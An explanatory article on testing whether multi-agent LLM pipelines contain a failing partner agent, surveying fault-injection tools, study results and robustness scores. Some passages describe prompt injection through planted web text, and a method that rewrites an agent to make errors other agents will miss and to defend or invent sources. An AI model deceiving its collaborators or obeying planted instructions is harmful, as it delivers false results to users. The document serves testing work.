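# Testing whether AI agent pipelines degrade gracefully when one agent goes wrong

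## Graceful degradation in a pipeline of AI agents

Graceful degradation is a system's ability to keep working at a reduced but acceptable level after part of it fails. The idea comes from the engineering of distributed computers and embedded control systems. It matters for AI because developers now build systems in which several agents share one task, each working from another's output. If one agent produces bad work, the others may catch the mistake, work around it, or build on it until it reaches the user. Testers make one agent fail on purpose to see which of these happens.

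An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text, with software that lets it act. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a suite for evaluating such systems, divides an agent into four parts: its inputs, the model that turns them into a decision, an interface for actions such as searching a database or running code, and its outputs. A pipeline, or workflow, is a group of agents that work on one task by passing messages and results to each other. A handoff is the passing of a message, a result or a piece of evidence from one agent to another.

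Suppose a town council wants a report on whether electric buses could replace its diesel ones. A researcher agent finds documents and writes notes. An analyst agent works out what the notes imply for the town's routes, a writer agent turns the analysis into a draft report, and a checker agent either approves the draft or sends it back. In a test, the experimenter changes the behaviour of one agent, called the partner agent. A receiving agent is one that gets the partner's output and must decide whether to use it. If the researcher is the partner, the analyst receives its notes directly, while the writer sees only the analysis and the checker sees only the draft.

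The bus report passes through a chain of agents, each taking over from the one before. In a star, one coordinator hands out subtasks and collects the results. A hierarchy has several levels of coordinators, each reporting to the level above. In a mesh, every agent can message every other.

Names for these layouts (also called topologies) vary between studies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the star "hub-and-spoke". Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, a framework for fault testing, distinguish sequential, hierarchical and cooperative designs. The "Flat" layout of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, is a chain, though it is easy to mistake for a mesh because one extra link carries the worker's evidence straight to the agent that makes the final decision.

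### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of the error.

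Suppose the researcher's document reader has a bug that drops footnotes. The bug is the fault, and it lies dormant until the researcher opens a brochure whose footnote limits the stated driving range to mild weather. The researcher's notes then give that range as if it held all year, which is the error. When the researcher hands the notes to the analyst, the researcher's service has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the analyst. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) makes the same distinction one step earlier, between an agent and the software tools it calls, by treating a failure of the tool's server as an external fault for the agent. The sequence of fault, error and failure can repeat at every handoff until the council buys buses that cannot finish their winter routes.

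Many errors never get that far. Avižienis and colleagues point to redundancy, whether deliberate or accidental, and to the chance that the system never uses the damaged part of its state. The checker might look up the range independently. The analyst might have a second brochure with the footnote intact, or the town's routes might be so short that range makes no difference. The council gets sound advice in all three cases, but only the checker's lookup is a designed safeguard.

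Agent systems tend to fail long after the fault that causes the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault whose effects reached the end of the run. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An LLM annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so these figures cannot show how often pipelines catch errors in general, but they suggest that a pipeline often has the time and evidence to catch one.

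Three terms describe what happens to the error in that interval. Adoption means that a receiving agent asserts its partner's error or relies on it. Mentioning or rejecting the error does not count. A cascade occurs when other agents adopt the error and pass it on, so that it reaches parts of the system the original fault did not touch. Containment means that the pipeline stops, corrects or flags the fault before it damages the final result or other agents' work.

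### What counts as graceful

Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed that designers write a family of specifications, ordered from strict to loose. A program meets its preferred specification while it can satisfy its strongest set of constraints. If the environment forces it onto a weaker set, it may also behave in ways that are "undesired but tolerated". The designer decides in advance how much worse the service may become. Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, described graceful degradation in terms of features, with the system dropping non-critical features and keeping critical ones as components fail.

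*Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) requires that a system's behaviour remain meaningful as it degrades, since otherwise any system that stayed running could be said to degrade gracefully. In the paper's example, when the newest version of a file becomes unavailable, a file store may offer an older state if that state is coherent, but not one that reflects half of an update. The number of operations missing from the older state measures how far the service has degraded. The bus report could go wrong in much the same way as a half-updated file, if a table gave the corrected range but the recommendation below it still relied on the old one.

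Another classical definition of graceful degradation concerns the kind of failure. *Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* defines a construction as degrading gracefully if, once too many of its components have failed, it fails only in the way they do. By that standard, if a pipeline's researcher agent stops answering, the pipeline should at worst stop answering too. If the writer agent invents findings to fill the gap, the pipeline gives a wrong answer instead of none and so hasn't degraded gracefully.

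The council would prefer a correct report on time. It could tolerate a late report, a report that leaves out the section on range and says so, or even a plain notice that the pipeline could not finish. A designer should want to rule out a polished report that gives the wrong range without warning. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong final result that arrives with no error message. In the older literature, Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.

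### Three kinds of bad partner

An agent has gone off-policy when it stops behaving as the developers assumed it would when they built the rest of the pipeline. (In reinforcement learning, the term refers to training on data that another policy generated.) The change may be invisible from outside. In the experiments of *MeshHeal* (2026), a study of self-repairing agent networks, two agents switch from a strong model to a weak one halfway through a stream of tasks, while their names, declared abilities and communication links stay the same. Routine maintenance can have a similar effect. Reid and colleagues warn that a new model version can fundamentally change how a multi-agent system behaves, and advise retesting any agent that receives one.

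Some partners are not deceptive but still unreliable, with replies that are late, incomplete or off the point. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnCoBench, a benchmark that tests how a main agent handles such partners. One partner reports an April clearance when asked about March. Another gives a person's experience as "5–30 years" when the job requires 12, so the main agent can't tell whether the person is eligible. A third overlooks the request altogether. The benchmark is designed so that the main agent can get the right evidence in each case by asking again.

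A faulty agent makes mistakes unintentionally, and asking it again may only produce the same mistake. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical supply chain in which a forecasting agent, otherwise good at its job, misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The procurement agent trusts the forecast and places rush orders for ten times the material needed. The forecast is complete and addresses what the procurement agent needed to know.

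A compromised agent follows an attacker's instructions, usually because of text planted in something it reads. A web page about buses might contain a hidden instruction for AI systems to recommend a particular manufacturer. Avižienis and colleagues class such faults as malicious, and note that an outside attack usually needs a vulnerability already present in the system. An LLM agent is vulnerable because its instructions and source material both arrive as text. Unlike an accidental misreading, a planted instruction can also be deliberately worded to get past the checker.

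The analyst may be unable to tell from a single message which kind of partner it is dealing with, because a wrong driving range looks the same whether it came from a lost footnote or from a saboteur. The distinction matters to the tester, since a pipeline that recovers well from late or vague replies may not resist a confident falsehood, let alone a deliberate one. Failures also differ in timing, and *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* separates those that persist until repaired from those that pass quickly and those that come and go in bursts.

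Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", and they measure it by how far one system lacks the means to tolerate another's failures. An analyst that can't check the researcher's notes trusts the researcher completely in this sense, even if it has been instructed to be sceptical.

### Why a wrong message crashes nothing

Conventional software catches many communication faults automatically. Checksums expose damaged data, timers expose missing replies, and a program that receives a malformed date can stop with an error. But agents mostly exchange ordinary language, and they can process a false sentence as easily as a true one. Wang and colleagues point out that an integrity check can confirm that a stored item is intact, but not that it is correct. The next agent may even make an error look more polished. *Dittany* (2026), a framework for repairing failed runs, describes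 how a plausible but unsupported result leads a downstream agent to write a well-formed continuation of it.

Zhou and colleagues, in their 2026 study of message faults, measured how often this hides a failure. They damaged messages between agents across 100 tasks and, for 8,335 of the failed runs, had complete records of whether anything had signalled trouble at the time. Overall, 20.7% of these failures were silent. The share depended heavily on what had happened to the message:

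| Fault in the message | Share of resulting failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the required content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Outdated message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Evidence handoff never delivered, or past its deadline | 0% |

The top figure partly reflects a strict pass mark. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that had lost three required evidence fields. The final answer still matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence behind the answer was incomplete. That may be the right standard for a council that must defend its decision in public. "Silent failure" in this study therefore covers some correct answers with inadequate support as well as wrong answers.

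A pipeline can return what looks like an answer even after a real crash. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, and found that in 26 of them a model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

### Telling a sturdy pipeline from a lucky one

Jia and colleagues argue that counting how often a pipeline completes its task cannot separate a robust system from one that got through on a lucky retry. Ma and colleagues list several sources of chance: the model, which may give different outputs for the same input, the tools it calls, workflows that change course while running, and automatic retries. A serious error may also happen not to matter, as in the town with short routes. In Zhou and colleagues' message-fault experiments, about a tenth of the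 runs in which the fault had a recorded effect on later agents still succeeded (1,457 runs).

High scores with reliable colleagues are also a poor guide to how well an agent copes when a colleague goes wrong. In UnCoBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98.7% of tasks with reliable colleagues, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 96.7%. When one colleague's first reply concerned the wrong context, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 45.8% and Claude Opus 5 only to 90.7%.

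The comparison is possible because Huang et al. made several versions of each of their 1,000 tasks, changing how one colleague replies but keeping the problem and its correct answer the same. This is a paired run, the field's basic experiment, in which testers run the same task with and without the fault and hold everything else fixed. Causing a fault on purpose to observe the response is called fault injection. In the bus example, the tester would run the pipeline once with the researcher's true notes and once with the range altered, then compare the two reports.

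To hold everything but the fault fixed, Zhou and colleagues sent their clean runs through the same interception software as the faulted ones, but set it to leave messages unchanged. They ran every combination three times and checked whether each fault had arrived. Of the 16,200 runs scheduled to receive a fault, 318 never did, and counting those as survivors would have made the pipelines look more robust than they were.

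The fault-free run in each pair also helps testers avoid blaming the fault for weaknesses the pipeline already had. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, ran 120 mathematics problems through a four-stage chain in which each later stage saw only its predecessor's output. They planted a bogus step and a wrong answer in the first stage. With the open model Qwen3-14B, the chain solved 57% of the problems without the fault and kept a little over a third of that accuracy with it. A single direct call to the same model solved 83%, so splitting up the task had lowered accuracy even without the fault. With Llama-3.1-8B, the chain solved only 20% without the fault, and adding the fault caused no detectable drop in accuracy. A tester who looked only at the size of the drop might have called that pipeline robust, when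 it simply had little accuracy to lose.

Since the agents' behavior varies from run to run, a small difference within a pair may be due to chance. Bu and colleagues repeated one set of their experiments from scratch and found that the scores moved by at most 4 problems in 120, which they could compare with the differences they attributed to the fault. Final scores also don't show how a pipeline reached its result. If both bus reports are sound, the checker may have caught the altered range, or the analyst may never have used it. To find out which, the tester has to follow the range through the saved messages, from the researcher's notes to the draft.

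## Making a partner agent fail on purpose

Engineers inject faults because many failures are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. According to Zhou and colleagues, early tools imitated hardware faults by altering the state of a processor and its memory. Later tools made a program's reads and writes fail, or disturbed the messages between the small services of a large application.

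*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, traces chaos engineering to Netflix's "Simian Army", a set of programs that caused failures in the company's live systems. One of them, Chaos Monkey, shuts down servers at random to check that the system can start replacements. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes chaos engineering as a way of testing hypotheses about resilience. The engineer states what the system should survive, injects a fault in production, and observes whether the system survives it.

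The same procedure works for a pipeline of agents. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, a page of AWS guidance, recommends running fault-injection experiments at least once a month, with written criteria for how much degradation is acceptable.

Other parts of the tradition fit agents less well. Chaos Monkey only has to switch off a server, but a tester who wants a plausible falsehood has to write one and check that it is false. Experimenting on live systems is also riskier when the agents can send messages or spend money, so most of the tests described here ran on benchmark tasks.

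Hardware fault injection, the oldest kind, can also be used to test agents. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight (a number inside the model) to imitate memory damage that the error correction in modern graphics processors cannot repair. They then ran the damaged model as an agent. Sometimes it repeated a single word fragment until it hit its output limit. In other runs it wrote fluent, correctly formatted actions that were wrong, for example because it had misread a number. A hardware fault can therefore produce an error of meaning, but the tester can't choose which one. Most pipeline tests alter text rather than weights.

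### Three places where a fault can enter

A tester can corrupt what an agent has been told to do, what it hands to others, or where its messages go. MAS-FIRE (Jia et al., February 2026) uses all three methods to introduce 15 types of fault.

| Where the fault enters | MAS-FIRE's fault types | What it might look like in the bus pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Role ambiguity, blind trust, conflicting instructions, ambiguous instructions | The checker's instructions tell it to accept everything the researcher reports |
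| Output | Inexecutable plan, loss of critical information, hallucination, memory loss, overfull context, wrong tool, wrong value passed to a tool, badly formatted tool request | The notes reach the analyst without the words "in mild weather" |
| Routing | Message cycle, message storm, broadcast to the wrong agents | The notes go back to the researcher instead of on to the analyst |

The faults in the first row alter either the system prompt, which sets out an agent's role, or the user's request. MAS-FIRE creates role ambiguity by merging two conflicting jobs, such as developer and tester, into one agent's prompt. It makes a request ambiguous by replacing "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". One of its examples of conflicting instructions combines a 10% discount on orders over $100 with a rule that the discount must not exceed $5. Jia and colleagues treat this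 as impossible to satisfy, but a programmer could sensibly read the rule as a cap. A tester can therefore easily plant something that is not clearly a fault.

For the second row, MAS-FIRE intercepts an agent's output before it reaches another agent or a tool. To change the meaning, a separate language model, GPT-5-mini, rewrites the text. It might replace a true statement with a plausible false one, delete a "likely", or insert an invented step of reasoning. For structural faults, an ordinary program can cut early messages out of the conversation history or remove a bracket from a tool request.

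Routing faults change how messages are delivered without changing their wording. A message cycle returns messages to their sender, a storm delivers the same message many times, and a misdirected broadcast sends a message to agents that don't need it.

### What the MAS-FIRE faults did

Jia and colleagues tested the faults on three existing systems, running each with OpenAI's GPT-5 and again with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT, which passes programming work along a fixed sequence of roles, was given 164 coding problems. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has a judge agent that sends faulty reasoning back for refinement, was given 400 questions. Camel, which pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out, was given 251 tasks in a simulated online shop. The main score was the share of tasks a system still solved with the fault, out of those it solved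 without it.

Routing faults did the least damage. MetaGPT still solved more than 93% of the tasks it had solved without faults, because its software discards duplicate messages and sends each agent only the types of message it subscribes to. Table-Critic and Camel have no separate messaging component where such faults could be injected, so the figure describes only one system, which already filters messages.

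Altered output did more harm, and GPT-5, the stronger model, handled it better than DeepSeek-V3. When the injector planted hallucinations in MetaGPT, the system kept 45.3% of its solved tasks with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. When it planted plans that could not be executed, the system kept 55.9% with GPT-5 and 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT stores messages in a pool that every agent can read, and GPT-5 made better use of this pool to compare what it had received with the original task.

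Corrupted instructions did the most damage. When the user's request contained a conflict or an ambiguity, MetaGPT still solved at most 13.7% of the tasks it had solved without the fault, and Table-Critic still solved between 16.7% and 40.5%. Some of that loss may have come from missing information rather than poor fault tolerance. An agent that receives "Organize the data appropriately" can't work out that the user wanted revenue in descending order, and in some runs the agents noticed the vagueness but had no way to ask about it.

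The blind-trust fault combines an instruction to accept a colleague's output without checking with errors planted in that output. Under this fault, MetaGPT (the linear system) and Camel solved none of the tasks they had solved before. In Table-Critic, the judge was told to trust the agent that generates the answers. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still solved 70.6% of the tasks it had solved before, but with GPT-5 it solved only 6.3%.

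Table-Critic starts its refinement loop only if its judge objects to an answer, so it can't repair an error the judge accepts. GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction closely and accepted the bad reasoning, so the loop, the pipeline's one safeguard, never began. DeepSeek-V3 often disregarded the instruction and challenged the answer anyway, so the loop could run. GPT-5 was arguably doing its job, since developers have good reasons to want agents that follow their system prompts, and some legitimate prompts tell an agent not to recheck another agent's work.

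A tester who only corrupts messages will therefore miss a serious weakness, because an agent that is good at spotting errors may stop looking for them when told to. This doesn't make weaker models safer in general, since GPT-5 scored better on planted hallucinations. Jia and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so small differences between their scores could be chance, but a gap of 64 percentage points over hundreds of questions could not.

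### Rewriting the agent or rewriting its messages

Blind trust stops a checking agent from catching errors. To study an agent that makes errors, a tester can either instruct it to make them or let it work normally and corrupt the messages it sends. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built an automatic method for each approach in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*.

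AutoTransform rewrites an agent's profile, the text that describes its role. A language model first identifies the agent's task from the profile. It then lists ways of getting that task wrong that the other agents would be unlikely to notice. Finally, it writes a new profile in which the agent keeps its old functions but makes those mistakes. In the bus pipeline, the researcher would still find documents and write notes, but it would also look for opportunities to misreport the documents.

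AutoInject alters an agent's messages after they are written, without changing the agent itself. The tester sets the probability that any given message is altered (P_m) and the share of lines or sentences altered within each chosen message (P_e). By default P_m is 1.0 and P_e is 0.2, so every message from the faulty agent has errors in a fifth of its lines. The tester also chooses the type of error, such as code that won't run or code that runs but does the wrong thing, and a language model writes the replacement lines.

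The two rates let a tester separate how often an agent errs from how badly. Suppose the researcher sends ten messages of 50 lines each. With P_m at 0.2 and P_e at 0.2, about two messages contain ten bad lines apiece. With P_m at 1.0 and P_e at 0.04, all ten messages contain two bad lines apiece. The pipeline receives about 20 bad lines either way, but in the first case they are bunched together, where a colleague may find them easier to spot. (In some of Huang and colleagues' systems, raising P_e improved the results for this reason.)

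AutoTransform isn't that precise. A faulty agent told to put errors in 20% of its lines may put them in 5% or in none. Some agents running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, lost track of their instructions as the conversation grew and began making the corrections other agents requested. Others made no errors because they couldn't think of one that was stealthy enough. The method also depends on the model's skill, so changing the model affects both how strong the fault is and how well the pipeline withstands it.

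An agent altered by AutoTransform behaves consistently. If the analyst questions the driving range, a transformed researcher can defend its false figure or invent a source for it. AutoInject instead inserts the error into the researcher's message, so when asked about it, the researcher may check its notes, find the true figure and be unable to explain the false one, unless AutoInject alters that reply too. AutoTransform is therefore better suited to testing how a pipeline handles an agent that persists in an error, and AutoInject to measuring how damage grows with the amount of error.

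### What newer tools can alter

More recent tools make it easier to inject faults into systems that other people have built. AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) intercepts a language model's replies and alters them before they reach the agent's software. Because most agents connect to their models in the same way, over the web, the tester doesn't have to change the agent's code.

AgentChaos offers six basic faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a truncated reply, garbled characters, and a reply in the wrong format. Each can affect either the reply's text or its tool request. Each can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls, or at random on 30% of calls, which makes 48 combinations. Another nine vary the position of the fault, and eight compound scenarios imitate specific failures, such as a cache that delivers the previous reply again, bringing the total to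 65.

AgentChaos' project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, gives results for several agent systems and four models. MapCoder, a pipeline of planning, coding and debugging agents, was affected most. On one set of programming problems, its success rate fell by 46 to 49 percentage points, averaged over the fault settings, compared with 15 to 24 points for the three other multi-agent systems. In the page's figures, MapCoder ranks last for all four models, but the order of the other three varies, even though the page states that the order of robustness was the same for every model. Truncated replies did the most harm, apparently because a partial answer can pass for a complete one, whereas a server error prompts a retry.

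*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool, llmmas-otel, which can disturb an agent system at four points. It can delay, drop or shorten a message as one agent sends it, and delay or drop it as another receives it. It can make an agent's tool slow, missing or unresponsive, or make it return malformed output, and it can do much the same to a call to the language model. It also records every run as a structured trace that marks where any fault occurred, so a tester can compare normal and faulty runs.

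To try it out, Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message from a planning agent to a coding agent by one second. In a two-agent demonstration, runs took about 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger system that develops software through long conversations between agents, they took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median was only 6.6 seconds because a few very slow runs raised the average. ChatDev's conversations also vary in length without any fault, so some of the slowdown may not come from the delay.

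These tools simulate unreliable partners better than misleading ones. They can make a message late, short or unreadable, and AgentChaos can put wrong values into a tool request. But neither has a standard fault that turns "150 miles in mild weather" into a fluent claim of 150 miles all year round. A tester needs something like AutoInject or MAS-FIRE's rewriting model to do that.

### What makes an injection sound

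Zhou and colleagues confirm that each fault reached its target by comparing the original message with the one delivered, and AgentChaos keeps both versions of every altered reply. This is harder to confirm when the agent's own choices determine whether it encounters the fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, by Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, describes an example. It introduces MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) Of 450 runs meant to contain faults, 55 received none. In 29 of those the agent never called a tool, and in the other 26 the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never occurred.

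Leaving out those 55 runs raised the measured drop in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%. The larger figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because excluding those runs may also change the mix of tasks. An agent that never calls a tool may be working on an easier task or answering from memory. AgentChaos runs the same risk by dropping tasks whose fault never triggered. It is safer to report both figures, as Iannillo and colleagues do.

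The altered message must arrive and must also be false. A rewriting model asked to plant an error may produce a harmless paraphrase or change a detail that nothing depends on. A person or a strict rule should check at least a sample of the altered messages against the facts.

The control run should pass through the same machinery as the faulty runs, as Zhou and colleagues' clean runs did. Iannillo and colleagues also checked whether the machinery affected the results by comparing runs that went through an idle MCP-Injector with runs that bypassed it. None of the 18 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, although one fell at the threshold. When a language model writes the faults, an idle injector is a weaker control, because the rewriting may change a message's tone and length along with its facts. A closer control would have the same model rephrase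 the message without adding an error.

The fault-injection code should also leave no label that reveals the fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models and other methods diagnose injected faults. It removes all markers of the injection before the diagnosis begins. The same precaution makes sense for the agents under test, because an analyst that reads "injected fault" in a message header hasn't detected the fault on its own.

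Finally, the tester should change one thing at a time. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool response in a normal run, then replays the recording with one response changed. If the agent then makes a call that isn't in the recording, the real tool answers it. In one scenario, an agent must give India's current population, and the altered response contains the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Three of the five agent configurations presented the old number as current. No other tool response had changed before that point, so the stale one is the natural explanation.

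MAS-FIRE's blind-trust fault is hard to interpret because it changes both the judge's instructions and the generator's reasoning. Running the pipeline with neither change, with each change alone, and with both would separate their effects. If the corrupted instructions did little harm when the reasoning was sound, and the judge caught most of the planted errors under its normal instructions, the damage would come from the combination.

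Changing one thing at a time doesn't show how a pipeline handles several faults at once, and real faults often occur together. Mazumder and Lia note that they did not test compound or cascading failures. A tester can start with single faults to learn what each one causes, then combine the ones that mattered.

### Do injected faults resemble natural ones?

The main objection to all these methods is that an invented fault may not behave like a real one. This problem predates language-model agents. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) addresses it for errors in a program's requests to its operating system. The problem is more pressing with agents because the tester often writes the content of the error as well as choosing its type.

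An injected error may be easier or harder to catch than a natural one. If an interceptor changes the driving range in the researcher's notes but leaves the quoted sentence from the brochure intact, the notes contradict themselves, which might not happen with a genuine misreading. AutoTransform, on the other hand, is designed to produce mistakes that other agents will miss. A pipeline's score could therefore be too high or too low, and the tester can't tell which from the score alone. Mazumder and Lia wrote their own scenarios for stale, contradictory and irrelevant data, and they advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis.

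MCP-Injector is the most thorough attempt here to base injected faults on recorded failures instead of guesses. Iannillo and colleagues collected discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP software. After filtering, they had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads by type of failure and how long it lasted. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 threads and agreed closely. Most threads described no failure, so the final mix of faults is based on 13,824 of them.

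In that mix, 71% of faults are explicit error messages, 19% are wrong or malformed results that arrive without an error, and 10% are delays or missing replies. About 91% are permanent. A tester might invent a very different mix. Gupta's hand-built faults include timeouts and rate limits that go away on a retry, and the simpler of the two agent designs in *ReliabilityBench* recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered. Under MCP-Injector's mostly permanent faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. Retrying doesn't help when a tool never recovers, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

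The records probably overrepresent permanent faults, because people are more likely to report a bug that persists and that they can reproduce than one that vanishes. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix of faults a stress profile, not an estimate of how often tools fail in service.

A realistic mix of faults in the profile also doesn't guarantee that agents will encounter faults in the same proportions. Permanent wrong results made up 12.5% of the faults in the profile but 29% of those that fired during the tests. Agents kept calling tools that returned wrong data because they got no signal to stop, and each call produced another fault. Intermittent faults made up 8% of the profile but only 0.3% of those that fired.

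The content of the faults is also less realistic than their frequency. To imitate an incorrect result, MCP-Injector replaces about 35% of the words in a tool's response with random values of the same type, a rate that Iannillo and colleagues set by hand. A real tool with a bug is more likely to return one coherent wrong number. The bit flips used by Rubey and colleagues produce more realistic mistakes because the damaged model generates them itself, but bit flips are only one cause of error, and a rare one.

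MCP-Injector leaves another gap for pipelines, because its records cover tools and its experiments used single agents. An incident record for partner agents would need to show how often researcher agents misread footnotes, how often analyst agents invent findings, and how those errors were worded. A developer whose pipeline is already in use can build a small version by collecting the researcher agent's real mistakes from saved runs, then replay them word for word.

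The realism a test needs depends on what the developer wants to learn. Estimating how many bus reports will be wrong next year requires a realistic mix of faults at realistic rates. To find out whether the checker will catch a false driving range, the developer needs only one that could plausibly have come from the researcher. If the checker approves it, the developer has found a real weakness, however rarely the fault occurs. A rejection is less informative, because a natural error might be worded more convincingly.

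## Scores that tell a contained fault from a spreading one

Telling a contained fault from a spreading one takes several scores, most of them simple fractions. Counting the bus reports that still come out right isn't enough.

### Survival, repair and silence

The basic score is retained success, the share of tasks solved without the fault that the pipeline still solves with it. Jia and colleagues call this the robustness score, and they add three rates that describe what happened during the run. The detect rate is the share of faulted tasks in which the system notices something abnormal and responds. Among the tasks with a response, the repair rate is the share in which the response corrects the fault, and the finish rate is the share that end with a correct result. MAS-FIRE calls these three the occurrence rate, local success rate and success rate. The silent share, which Zhou and colleagues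 measured for damaged messages, is the share of failures that come with no error or warning.

Suppose pipeline A solves 160 tasks without the fault and 120 of those with it. Its agents detect the fault in 100 tasks, repair it in 90 of them, and finish 84 correctly. Of the 40 failures, the pipeline stops with an alarm in 10 and delivers the other 30 as finished work.

| Score | Formula | Pipeline A |
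|---|---|---|
| Retained success | tasks solved both with and without the fault ÷ tasks solved without it | 120 ÷ 160 = 75% |
| Detect rate | tasks with a response to the fault ÷ tasks given the fault | 100 ÷ 160 = 62.5% |
| Repair rate | tasks in which the response fixed the fault ÷ tasks with a response | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Finish rate | tasks with a response and a correct result ÷ tasks with a response | 84 ÷ 100 = 84% |
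| Silent share | failures with no alarm ÷ all failures | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |

Only 84 of the 120 successes followed a detection. In the other 36, no agent reacted to the fault and the answer was still right, perhaps because it didn't depend on the altered fact. Those tasks raise retained success without showing that the pipeline can contain a fault.

The agents missed the fault in 60 tasks, and 24 of those failed silently. The other 16 failures came after the agents detected the fault. The simplest explanation is that the pipeline couldn't repair the fault in ten of these tasks and stopped with an alarm, while in six it repaired the fault too late. For example, the analyst might correct the range in its own notes after the writer has already copied the old one into the draft. The gap between the repair rate and the finish rate reflects the damage left after a repair. That gap can be large. When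 Jia and colleagues corrupted tool requests, the systems fixed every fault they responded to, but in the worst case only a little over 61% of those tasks ended correctly.

Now suppose pipeline B also keeps 120 of its 160 tasks, but raises an alarm in 35 of its 40 failures. Retained success is 75% for both pipelines. Pipeline A delivers 150 reports, and 30 of them, or one in five, are wrong. Pipeline B delivers 125, and five of them, or one in 25, are wrong. A council using A would have to check everything. With B, it could reasonably act on a report after a quick check, and it would know which 35 jobs to hand to a person.

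Pipeline B's alarms are useful only if they are rare when nothing is wrong, and retained success doesn't measure this. If B halts on a good task in the fault-free run, that task is not included in the 160. The tester therefore has to count false alarms separately, over all the fault-free runs.

The detect rate also needs a stricter definition than the one in MAS-FIRE, which counts any response that Jia and colleagues class as fault-tolerant. Under the blind-trust fault, the detect rate was 100% in all three systems, including the two that solved no tasks. When every task counts as a detection, the finish rate is the same as retained success. A more useful rule would count a detection only if an agent questions the affected content, rechecks it or reports a problem.

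### How far the error travels and what it costs

Error coverage is the number of agents that have adopted the error, divided by the number of agents in the pipeline. If the analyst and the writer adopt the researcher's false range and the checker rejects it, coverage is three out of four. Leaving out the researcher, who started with the error, gives two out of three. Either version works if the tester states which one they used, but an advantage of leaving out the researcher is that a score of zero means the error didn't spread.

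Coverage changes during a run, so a single figure at the end can mislead. For example, coverage among the receiving agents may rise to two thirds, then fall to zero after the checker sends the draft back and the writer and analyst correct their work. That pipeline contained the fault, but only after it had spread, and it would have done worse if the writer could publish without waiting for the checker. Recording coverage after each handoff shows both the peak and the recovery. Recording which agents have seen the error also helps, because a checker that hasn't yet received the draft shouldn't be counted as having resisted the error.

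Containment usually takes extra work. The natural measure of this overhead is the extra work as a fraction of the work done without the fault. If the bus pipeline normally takes 20 turns and the false range makes it take 29, the overhead is 45%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of the same form to compare teams of agents with a single agent. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the teams with a coordinator averaged 27.7, an overhead of 285%. Both had the same budget of reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so turns can rise sharply without an equal rise in tokens, and testers should report the two separately.

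They should also report the resources used by successful runs separately from those used by failed ones. Otherwise, a pipeline that stops at the first anomaly will look very efficient on average, and one whose agents debate an error for an hour but still deliver it will look careful.

### The error amplification factor

In their better-known result, Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4. These figures don't measure how many more wrong answers each layout produces.

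The paper has two amplification factors. The task-level factor is the failure rate of a multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent. Calculated from the paper's average success rates, it ranges from about 0.98 to 1.18, depending on the layout. The trace-level factor comes from an analysis of the tokens in execution traces, the records of what agents wrote and did while working. The 17.2 and 4.4 figures are both trace-level.

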